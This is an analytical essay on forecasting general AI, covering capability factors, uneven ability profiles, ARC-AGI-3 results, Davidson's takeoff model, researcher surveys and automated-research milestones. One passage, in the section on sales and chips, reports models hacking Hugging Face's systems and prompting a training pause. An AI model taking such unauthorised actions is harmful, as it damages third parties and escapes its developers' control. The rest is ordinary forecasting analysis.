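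Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* repeats the analysis with newer models and a wider range of tests. Its first component captures about half the variation in scores. The tests all have positive and fairly similar weights on it, as we would expect from a general capability. Models score high on a weaker second component if they are good at operating computers and finishing office tasks but less good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness".

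Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the dominant factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers work on each. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. The experiments on transfer between subjects gave mixed results.

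The difference matters for forecasts when money runs short and developers neglect some abilities. Those abilities could still improve in a deep world, but they would stop improving in a contingent one.

### Why a correlation between scores is not a correlation between dates

Epoch AI also compared tests in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. This correlation measures how similarly two tests rank the same models, not when models reach human level on either test. It would therefore be a mistake to put 0.73 into the formula for the last ability, which would give 13.2 years.

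Three successive models might score 70, 80 and 90 on a reading test and 10, 15 and 20 on a test of spatial reasoning. The models rank in the same order on both tests, so the rank correlation is perfect. If people score 80 on both tests, the second model matches them in reading. At the same rate of improvement, the fifteenth model would be the first to match them in spatial reasoning.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's capability index, places the capability of models and the difficulty of tests on one scale. If capability rises by 10 points a year and two tests differ in difficulty by 50 points, models will pass the harder test five years after the easier one, even though a single number explains all their scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and points out that distances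 on such a scale partly reflect the modelling assumptions. So we can't simply read the number of years between two tests off the scale.

Differences in the models' release dates also inflate the correlation. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any test. For example, a model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 in law, chemistry and programming, whether or not these abilities are related.

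A common factor in existing scores is least informative about abilities that no model has yet. If every model scores zero on a test of such an ability, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. The date of general AI depends on these missing abilities.

The factor is still some evidence that the dates are correlated. If much of the factor comes from training compute, a shortage of chips would probably delay many abilities at once. So I expect ρ to be above zero, but I don't know of any data that would determine its value.

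### An uneven profile

The points out of 10 that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 for each ability show how unevenly one developer's models improved.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
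| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Retrieving memories accurately | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three abilities contributed 19 of the 30 points, and three others didn't improve at all. The scores are coarse, and this pattern partly reflects what OpenAI chose to build. The scored version of GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so its zeros for vision and hearing don't mean that these abilities were especially hard to add.

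A strong ability can partly hide a weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving the model a very long text to work from, such as all the code of a program. This is expensive and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. The researchers call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people who mistake them for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

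By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had added no newer models to the definition's website, so the zero for memory storage is not reliable evidence of what models in late 2026 can do.

### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

A more recent test shows how fast a gap can close. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games need no language or specialised knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The best AI system scored 0.5% in March 2026.

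ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% that September. Both figures come from comparable settings, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. In between, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the same kind of software around it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

GPT-6 Astra did much better with software that kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. It scored 99.9% at a high reasoning setting, and 96.7% even with reasoning set to none. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that a newer OpenAI model scored 100% in November. Depending on the software used, that would be a negligible gain over 99.9% or a large one over 62.7%.

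OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the same two features had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With them enabled, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Part of its seeming inability to learn the games was therefore a failure to keep track of what it had worked out. When engineers fixed that problem, the model could make use of abilities it already had.

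ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people, even once they could solve the games. In one set of runs with the better software, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had recruited these people from the public without selecting for skill at puzzles.

I think this is evidence against assuming that the last abilities will take decades because models currently score near zero. The score of 0.5% in March was a poor guide to the score in September. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Learning a game over one session is also much less than learning a job over several months. And we can't tell from the score whether the gain came from a general improvement in reasoning or from work by OpenAI on this kind of problem in particular,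 so we can't use it to settle whether we live in Epoch AI's deep world or its contingent one.

### A few shared factors, or one problem at a time?

Rohin Shah, who expected single systems to overtake assembled ones, has argued that AI might surpass people at many tasks within a short time. He thinks people can learn so many tasks quickly because of a few underlying factors, such as the ability to absorb culture. In his view, doing almost any task well requires close to the human level of these factors, so AI will beat people at few tasks until it approaches that level.

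Suppose 1,000 tasks each require between 90% and 110% of the human level on the same few factors. If AI systems improve by 5 percentage points a year on those factors, they go from completing none of the tasks to completing all of them in four years. Anyone counting completed tasks would have seen no progress for decades before that, which is why Shah dislikes this measure.

The record so far only partly fits Shah's argument. Models reached gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics while still lacking long-term memory, so some very demanding tasks evidently don't need every human ability. He could answer that an olympiad problem is unusual because it takes a few hours and the question contains everything the contestant needs. Most jobs also require people to remember what a client said last month, notice when something looks wrong and learn from colleagues.

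Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, take the opposite approach and go through the missing abilities one by one. Khoja also co-wrote the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. On part of a spatial reasoning test, OpenAI's models improved from 44% to 71% in 15 months, compared with 89% for people. On a test of navigation from memory, they improved from 39% to 60%. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will close these gaps, and they expect the same for speech. They suspect the large companies haven't made speech a priority, because a start-up, Sesame AI, still had far better voice models.

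Khoja and Hiscott make an exception for storing new memories, or continual learning. Developers freeze a model's parameters after training, so it can't learn anything lasting from its work. They expect that fixing this will take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that some company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Because memory storage is worth 10 points, no model can pass 95% without earning more than half of them. The forecast therefore depends heavily on one breakthrough, and we can't predict when it will happen by extrapolating the other nine abilities.

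The sudden change that Shah expects could happen even if the world is as Khoja and Hiscott describe. If 700 of 1,000 office tasks require someone to remember the past few weeks, a model that has every ability except long-term memory can do at most 300. Once developers add long-term memory, it can do all 1,000. The jump comes from a single ability that many tasks need, so it can happen even if the other abilities didn't rise together.

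The two accounts differ in how much warning forecasters would get. If Shah is right, a forecaster who measures the underlying factors can anticipate the jump, because those factors rise steadily towards the human level. If one unsolved problem is the obstacle, the measurable factors may all look sufficient for years while nobody knows how long that problem will take to solve.

### Past human level before becoming general

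By the time the last ability reaches human level, the others will have had extra time to improve. In the example with a correlation of 0.75, the first ability reaches human level 6.2 years before general AI, and the average ability does so 3.1 years before. These leads double if the dates are independent. The first general system would be at exactly human level in every ability only if all ten reached that level on the same day.

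Human level also isn't a natural stopping point. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see, which isn't necessarily simple. Chess and advanced mathematics mattered much less, so a computer may pass us early and by a wide margin at tasks we find hard, while still struggling with some that any child can do.

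Mathematics shows how a profile can hide this. GPT-5 had full marks in 2025 because the scale stops at what a highly proficient, well-educated adult can do. By July 2026, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, but it could not have scored higher than GPT-5 on that scale. The same model scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can solve.

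The first system that passes as general will probably do some kinds of work in a day that would take people years, because its weakest ability determines when it qualifies, and its strongest ones may have passed people long before. Not every ability will far exceed the human level. Spelling, for example, can't improve beyond perfect accuracy, and developers may stop working on a skill once it satisfies their customers.

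Some important effects of AI may therefore come before general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it, including one that can design and carry out complex cyberattacks on power grids or banks. Such a system needs great skill with computers but may not need to hear rhythm, draw pictures or remember a film from last weekend. A forecast of when it will arrive has to be based on the skills it needs, because the expected date of general AI could be years too late.

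## How large a gap do forecasts put between partial and full automation?

We can split a forecast of general AI into two parts: when AI will do a substantial share of cognitive work, and how much longer it will then take to do nearly all of it. The gap between the two is about three years in the median run of a well-known 2023 model. An older method, which extrapolates from researchers' sense of their own progress, gives a gap of well over a century.

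### Extrapolating one subfield at a time

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), Hanson guessed that probability-based AI, a field he had worked in two decades earlier, had since covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeably speeding up. Over the next five years he asked veterans of other subfields to make the same kind of estimate for theirs.

If a subfield covers a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same speed, the number of years remaining is

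20 / f − 20

That gives 380 years for 5% and 180 years for 10%. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, and the last column below extrapolates from some of them, assuming a constant rate of progress.

| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Distance covered in 20 years | Human level at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | past human level 20 years earlier | already reached |
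| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 2093 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 2192 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 2196 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 2392 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | after 3994 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | after 5997 |

A forecaster still has to choose among these dates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, which puts it 372 years after 2020. If general AI needs every ability, the slowest subfield sets the date, and the same method puts general AI thousands of years away.

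The result also depends on who answers. AI Impacts applied the same arithmetic to 107 answers from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers and got 36 years. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their subfield implied 24 years, while those from the eight researchers with at least twenty years implied 142.

Hanson trusts researchers with long experience of a problem more than people who think about AI in general. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, he argued that generalists rely on simple theories and neglect messy details, whereas someone who has spent 20 years on a problem remembers every obstacle that remains. But an average over 20 years includes the slow early years, and extrapolating it in a straight line ignores the acceleration that two thirds of researchers in the 2016 survey reported in their subfields.

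The method also treats AI as a set of separate subfields, each advancing with its own techniques. That assumption no longer fit language work once general-purpose models arrived, because a better model improved translation, summarising and question answering together. Cardie's answer implies human-level language processing in 2093, but by 2025 GPT-5 scored full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. The estimates for robotics are harder to judge, since general-purpose models still lagged in physical work in 2026.

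Hanson himself told AI Impacts that past experience is a good guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. In language processing, the tools and incentives changed completely within a few years.

Extrapolating the percentages in a straight line also leaves out how fast the inputs were growing. The computing power available to AI researchers rose roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before 2012. If every further 20 years of progress takes another thousandfold increase, 372 years of progress takes an increase of about 10^56, which is physically impossible. So either progress depends mainly on something other than computing power, or a subfield that has covered 5% of the distance is much closer to the end than that figure suggests. The history of AI progress in language favours the second explanation.

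### Davidson's model, step by step

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson measures the gap in computation instead of years of research. He asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them.

Each task counts in proportion to its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that companies could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year if they made this a priority. Davidson estimates that automating a fifth of cognitive tasks, the starting point, would add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

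The model works as follows:

1. Each task has a training requirement, which is the effective compute it takes to train a system that can do it. It also has a running requirement, which is the compute it takes to run enough copies to replace the people who do the task now.
2. In the central case, a system that can do every task takes 10^36 FLOP to train with the algorithms of 2020, and one that can do the easiest 20% takes 10^32.
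3. For each period, the model multiplies the quality of algorithms, the computation a dollar buys and the dollars spent on the largest training run. The product is the effective compute of that run.
4. AI takes over the tasks whose requirements it now meets, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and algorithms.
5. The extra output and research raise the three quantities in step 3, and the calculation starts again.

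The gap in the second step is a factor of 10,000. Davidson gets this number by weighing several rough comparisons. For example, GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it a factor of about 100,000. The gap would be wider still if the first tasks require training only on exercises that take seconds and the last ones require training on projects that take a month.

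Comparing human brains suggests a narrower gap. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher, so a tenfold larger brain would add about 120 points if the pattern held that far. Training a tenfold larger model might take 100 times (two orders of magnitude) more compute. Davidson admits this extrapolation is heroic. He settles on a gap of four orders of magnitude but considers anything from one to eight plausible.

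The brain comparison probably deserves the least weight because it treats ability as a single quantity. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. A system this uneven could automate many tasks long before it can do the last ones, so the gap may well be wider than brain sizes suggest.

Davidson first estimates how fast developers would cross the gap without any help from AI itself. Once investors recognise what AI is worth, he expects the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips to triple every year until it reaches a limit. He expects world spending on these chips to double about every three years. The efficiency of chips and of algorithms also doubles every two to three years at first. Together, these trends increase effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and by 0.4 once the largest run's share stops rising. At an average of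 0.5, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

AI's own work shortens this. If AI does half of the tasks in research, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the output. Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, until the tasks that only people can do hold everything else up. When AI does a share x of the tasks, the total gain lies between

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)^3

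For half of the tasks, that is a gain of 2 to 8 times. For three quarters, it is 4 to 64 times.

| Version of the estimate | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full model, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied assumptions | 3 |

The median run is faster than the central case partly because its gap is narrower, at 3.3 orders of magnitude. Davidson discarded combinations of assumptions under which AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy in 2023, and this removed many of the wide gaps. The middle 80% of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. His personal estimate has the same median but a wider range, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he allows for sudden jumps in capability and for delays that the model leaves out.

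The compute needed to run the system hardly affects these results. In Davidson's central case, the world could run about ten trillion copies of the system by the time anyone could train it. Epoch AI estimates a far smaller number for the chips shipped through 2027, at most 171 million agents on leading models. Davidson's figure is for a later date, with many more chips and better algorithms, but a shortage of chips could still slow the early stages of automation.

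### Why a wide gap can bring general AI sooner

Suppose AI can do every task once training runs reach 10^36 FLOP. If the first 20% of tasks need 10^34, AI starts to speed up research only when developers are already close to 10^36. If the first 20% need 10^32, it starts to help when training runs are a hundred times smaller. The period of partial automation is longer in the second case, but it ends earlier because AI starts speeding up research sooner. Seeing AI automate some work early is therefore a poor reason to expect general AI late, even if the remaining tasks are much harder.

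The model is less informative about whether the work is done by one AI system or by many narrow ones working together. Davidson counts either as "AGI" and thinks his model fits the second better. But the model determines what AI can do from the size of the largest single training run, which fits an industry that adapts a few general-purpose models better than one that trains a separate system for every task.

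Investment has not followed the model's timing. Davidson assumed that investment would take off when AI could readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year on his figures. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was only about $46 billion, but the company had already signed computing contracts worth hundreds of billions. Revenue understates what AI could already do, so this comparison is only a rough test. If developers use up the easiest increases in spending before AI can automate 20% of tasks, they will have fewer left between there and full automation. Both milestones would then come earlier, but the time between them could be longer.

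### From orders of magnitude to years

Barnett made a similar guess in the 2023 essay that contains his trillion-dollar example. He thought a model that can automate almost everything people do would take 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more training compute than one that can automate a few valuable tasks. He starts from a less capable system than Davidson does, so his gap should be somewhat larger even if the two agree about how hard the last tasks are.

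Converting a gap into years requires assuming a growth rate. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute can do each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude (log10(15) = 1.18).

| Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at 0.5 a year | Years at 1.18 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Davidson's low value) | 2 | 0.9 |
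| 4 (Davidson's central value) | 8 | 3.4 |
| 5 (Barnett's low value) | 10 | 4.3 |
| 8 (Davidson's high value) | 16 | 6.8 |
| 10 (Barnett's high value) | 20 | 8.5 |

The growth rate matters about as much as the choice between the two authors' ranges. At the faster rate, developers would cross 10 orders of magnitude, the top of Barnett's range, in 8.5 years, but they would need longer than that to cross 5 orders of magnitude at the slower rate.

 

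Neither rate can hold indefinitely. If a training run costs $1 billion today and the price of computation halves every two and a half years, fivefold annual growth in computation brings the cost to about $290 billion after 4.3 years and about $83 trillion after 8.5 years. Davidson puts world economic output at about $100 trillion. Covering the low end of Barnett's range in 4.3 years would therefore be demanding but conceivable, while the high end would take longer than 8.5 years unless AI greatly speeds up research or economic growth.

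Barnett's range also depends on whether his guess already includes better algorithms. If he meant physical computation alone, only the fivefold growth counts, and the range becomes 7 to 14 years.

### Partial automation in GATE

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, lets users explore scenarios by choosing assumptions, including how much effective compute full automation requires. It then calculates investment, automation and economic growth year by year.

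It separates two effects of computing power. More compute for training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, while more compute for inference increases the number of "digital workers" on the tasks it can already do. A company with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between training a model that can also draft contracts and running more copies of the one that answers customers' emails.

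Partial automation raises output, and part of that output pays for more AI. The size of the increase depends on what happens to the workers AI displaces, and *GATE* covers two extreme cases. Suppose 100 people do 100 tasks, one each, and AI takes over 50. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks now has two people. If they leave the labour force instead, each remaining task still has one person, and the unautomated tasks limit output more.

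The basic version of *GATE* also assumes perfect foresight. The model's planner knows in advance what each investment in AI will achieve, so it can invest in full automation before partial automation has proved worthwhile. In an optional setting, investors are unsure how much compute automation takes and revise their beliefs as they see results. Epoch AI expects such uncertainty to reduce investment and slow automation.

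*GATE* uses a fixed list of tasks, with no new ones added over time, and one simple rule for automating them. It doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work. Because the user sets the requirement for full automation, the model can be used to work out the consequences of a wide or narrow gap, but it isn't independent evidence of how wide the gap is.

### Every task, or every occupation?

In surveys of AI researchers, forecasts for two descriptions of *full* automation differ by 56 to 104 years, depending on the survey. This gap therefore doesn't measure how long partial automation will last.

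Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked one group of researchers when unaided machines would be able to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another group when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time.

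Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the fourth in a series of surveys of researchers. AI Impacts carried out this survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The researchers' answers for partial and full automation were decades apart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found the same pattern in the first survey.

| Survey | Even chance of automating every task | Even chance of automating every occupation | Difference |
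|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the difference, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to predict when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have included physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have ignored the instructions and estimated when companies would *adopt* the machines.

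Hanson would expect concrete examples to have this effect, since he thinks people are overconfident about anything they consider in the abstract. He told AI Impacts that a similar mismatch between answers about computers' abilities and answers about lost jobs was a reason to distrust researchers' 40- or 50-year forecasts. But the mismatch doesn't show that the later date is correct.

The form of the probability question makes a large difference. In the 2023 survey, respondents who named the year in which they thought the chance of automating every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. The gap between tasks and occupations also depends on the probability chosen. Grace and colleagues reported forecasts of a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of only ten years.

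AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions into one estimate and notes that the dates for tasks have received far more attention. Combining them makes sense if respondents had the same event in mind for both questions and their answers differed only because of the wording. If many respondents were thinking of adoption or physical work, the combined date doesn't correspond to any specific event.

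Another part of the 2023 survey, which covered 39 separate tasks, gives a better measure of partial automation. Researchers expected most of these to be feasible by 2033 and all tasks by 2047, a gap of at least 14 years. Part of the gap comes from different conditions. A single task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, at any running cost. For the final milestone, machines had to be both better and cheaper than people. A large enough collection of specialised systems would meet either condition, without any single general system.

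Some of these forecasts were soon out of date. In 2023 researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting solutions to long-standing open problems. The 2024 survey was also more than 18 months old when it came out. Only about 10% of invited researchers responded, and the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

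### Two questions on Metaculus

Two questions on the forecasting website Metaculus look better suited to measuring the gap. One asks when developers will announce the first "weakly general" AI. The other asks when the "first general AI system" will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", and 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists it among its recommended forecasts. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions on AGI showed August 2028 for the first and October 2032 for the second, just over four years later.

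Both questions require a single system. The weakly general system must pass a conversational Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from limited play. The general system must pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

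Part of the four-year gap is therefore a forecast about robots, while most of the other forecasts cover only cognitive tasks. The first date also depends on whether anyone runs the tests. A developer has little commercial reason to teach its best model an old video game under the required conditions, so the weakly general system could exist for some time before the question resolves. That would make the measured gap shorter than the real one.

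Neither question requires the system to be cheap or anyone to use it, so a four-year gap between them is compatible with a much longer wait before AI takes over most office work.

### What cost and adoption do to the gap

| Forecast | Starting point | End point | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's method, at 5–10% per 20 years | 20% of the distance in a typical subfield | human level | 160 to 320 |
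| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | most of 39 listed tasks feasible | every task, better and cheaper | at least 14 |
| Barnett's range, at 1.18 orders of magnitude a year | a few valuable tasks | almost everything people do | 4.3 to 8.5 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general system | general system with robotic skills | about 4 |
| Davidson, median run | 20% of cognitive tasks by value | all cognitive tasks | 3 |

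The rows measure different things, so some of the disagreement would disappear if everyone forecast the same two events. For example, covering 20% of the distance in a subfield may not automate a single job in it, whereas automating 20% of tasks by value would transform the economy.

The gap can depend on whether a forecast requires AI to be cheaper than people. Suppose an AI can answer routine customer complaints in 2026 for much less than a person costs. In 2028, another AI becomes the first to prepare a difficult legal case, but running it costs $5,000 and the work is worth only $500 to the client. The two milestones are two years apart if the forecaster counts only capability. If the price falls fivefold a year, the legal work becomes worth buying after another 1.4 years, so a forecaster who requires AI to be cheaper than people gets a gap of 3.4 years.

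Adoption can widen the gap further or close it. The early system may be so limited that companies need six years to reorganise their work around it, which brings them to 2032. The later one may fit into a law firm almost as easily as a new colleague and spread within a year of becoming affordable, in 2030. In practice, AI would then take over the harder task first. Davidson thinks something similar could happen across the whole economy, with much of AI's impact arriving quite suddenly after AI has surpassed people, because weaker systems take longer to put to use.

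## Would specialised AI for programming and research bring general AI sooner?

Developers can sell an AI that is good at programming, just as they can sell one that is good at accounting, but they can also use the programming AI to build the next AI. Early success in programming could therefore bring general AI sooner by speeding up research and by bringing in revenue for larger training runs. It could also delay general AI, because customers may be content with a programming system and pay for nothing broader, or because serving them takes chips and engineers away from research.

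### Sales, chips and engineers

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop in which a better model brings in more revenue, which buys chips and data for the next one. They consider it self-evident that this already happens inside AI companies, even though AI has so far added little to GDP. But the companies fund more of their spending with money from investors, who expect future returns, than with current revenue. A popular programming product can therefore speed up research before it makes any profit, and a disappointing one could lead investors to withhold money for broader systems.

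Fast-growing sales at one company can also exaggerate the effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributed the apparent acceleration in AI revenue to Anthropic, and thought Anthropic's growth might slow to the field's overall rate now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Customers who switch between the two companies don't add to total AI revenue.

Serving customers also takes chips away from research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and needs 300,000 chip-years of research to reach general AI. Without customers or new chips, this takes three years. If it uses 30% of its chips to serve customers, and the income buys 60% more chips each year, it takes 2.7 years. If it still uses 30% for customers but no more chips are for sale, it takes 4.3 years.

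Anthropic was somewhere between these cases in 2026. Its margins were high, so its products easily earned enough to buy more chips than they used, but it had more demand than it could serve, so money was probably not what limited it. The effect on staff is harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell how much product work slows research unless companies publish how many researchers and how many engineers they employ, as Cunningham and colleagues would like them to.

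Specialised systems could also take sales from general ones. When a programmer switches from Claude to Cursor's Composer, Anthropic loses a customer. These lost sales matter less while specialised systems are built on general-purpose models, as Composer is on Kimi K2.5, because someone still has to pay for a better base model. They would matter more if most customers decided existing models were good enough, but there was little sign of that in 2026.

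Early capability can also delay general AI by causing accidents or alarm. OpenAI paused some training after its models hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules at about the time the company described how AI was speeding up its research.

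### From an automated coder to superintelligence

The main forecast built on faster research comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) follows AI through a sequence of milestones:

1. An *automated coder* is good enough that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
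2. A *superhuman AI researcher* also has better "research taste" than people. Research taste is the judgement to choose promising experiments and to recognise when an idea has failed.
3. A *top-expert-dominating AI* matches or beats the best human experts in virtually every field.
4. *Superintelligence* is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Each stage shortens the wait for the next. As AI takes over coding, researchers can run more experiments and find better algorithms sooner. Better algorithms improve the AI's research taste, so each experiment is more informative, which speeds up progress again. The forecasting model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would require.

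The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it projected a smaller AI speedup of research before that point. Within months, the forecast moved back towards the earlier one. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that his colleague Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The project said in a later update that its dates had become slightly earlier still.

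A median of mid-2028 means Kokotajlo thought the automated coder was as likely to arrive before then as after. It isn't a date for general AI, since an automated coder could still be poor at law or running a business. The milestone is also defined by what a company would choose if it had to, so it could be reached without anyone losing a job.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. The METR researcher who wrote the note suspects that nobody can define time horizons well enough to settle the parameter's value, and would rather measure how much AI speeds up people's work.

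Intuition also plays a part. The AI Futures Project guesses that the two forecasters differ mainly because Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer. Their main disagreement about the period after the automated coder is how quickly AI's research taste will improve.

A forecaster who expects an automated coder early therefore doesn't have to expect everything else early. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) broadly agreed with Lifland but expected the automated coder sooner and top-expert-dominating AI later than he did.

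### When coding comes early and judgement doesn't

Suppose that in mid-2027 it would take 11 more years of research, at the pace people manage without AI, to build systems that beat top experts in every field. Suppose also that an automated coder doubles that pace, and that automating research judgement as well raises it to ten times the original. If the coder arrives in mid-2028, researchers will have done one year's worth of the work by then. They will do another three years' worth by the start of 2030, if research judgement is automated at that point. The remaining seven years' worth will then take 0.7 years, until September 2030.

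| Automated coder | Research judgement | Top experts beaten in every field |
|---|---|---|
| mid-2028 | start of 2030 | September 2030 |
| mid-2027 | mid-2029, because faster coding speeds it up | March 2030 |
| mid-2027 | start of 2030, unaffected by faster coding | August 2030 |
| mid-2028 | never automated | mid-2033 |
| mid-2027 | never automated | start of 2033 |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a change in the coder's date changes later dates by less. If the coder arrives a year earlier and also speeds up work on judgement, the final date comes six months earlier. It comes only about five weeks earlier if judgement has to wait for something else, such as records of which long research projects turned out well. If nobody automates judgement at all, the final date is almost three years later, however well AI writes code.

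There are good reasons to think that coding is ahead. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided they need few new ideas and people can check the results easily and cheaply. For AI to succeed 90% of the time, the tasks would have to be ones that take a person hours or days.

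Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgement more directly. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and additional computing for experiments. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would grade conference submissions.

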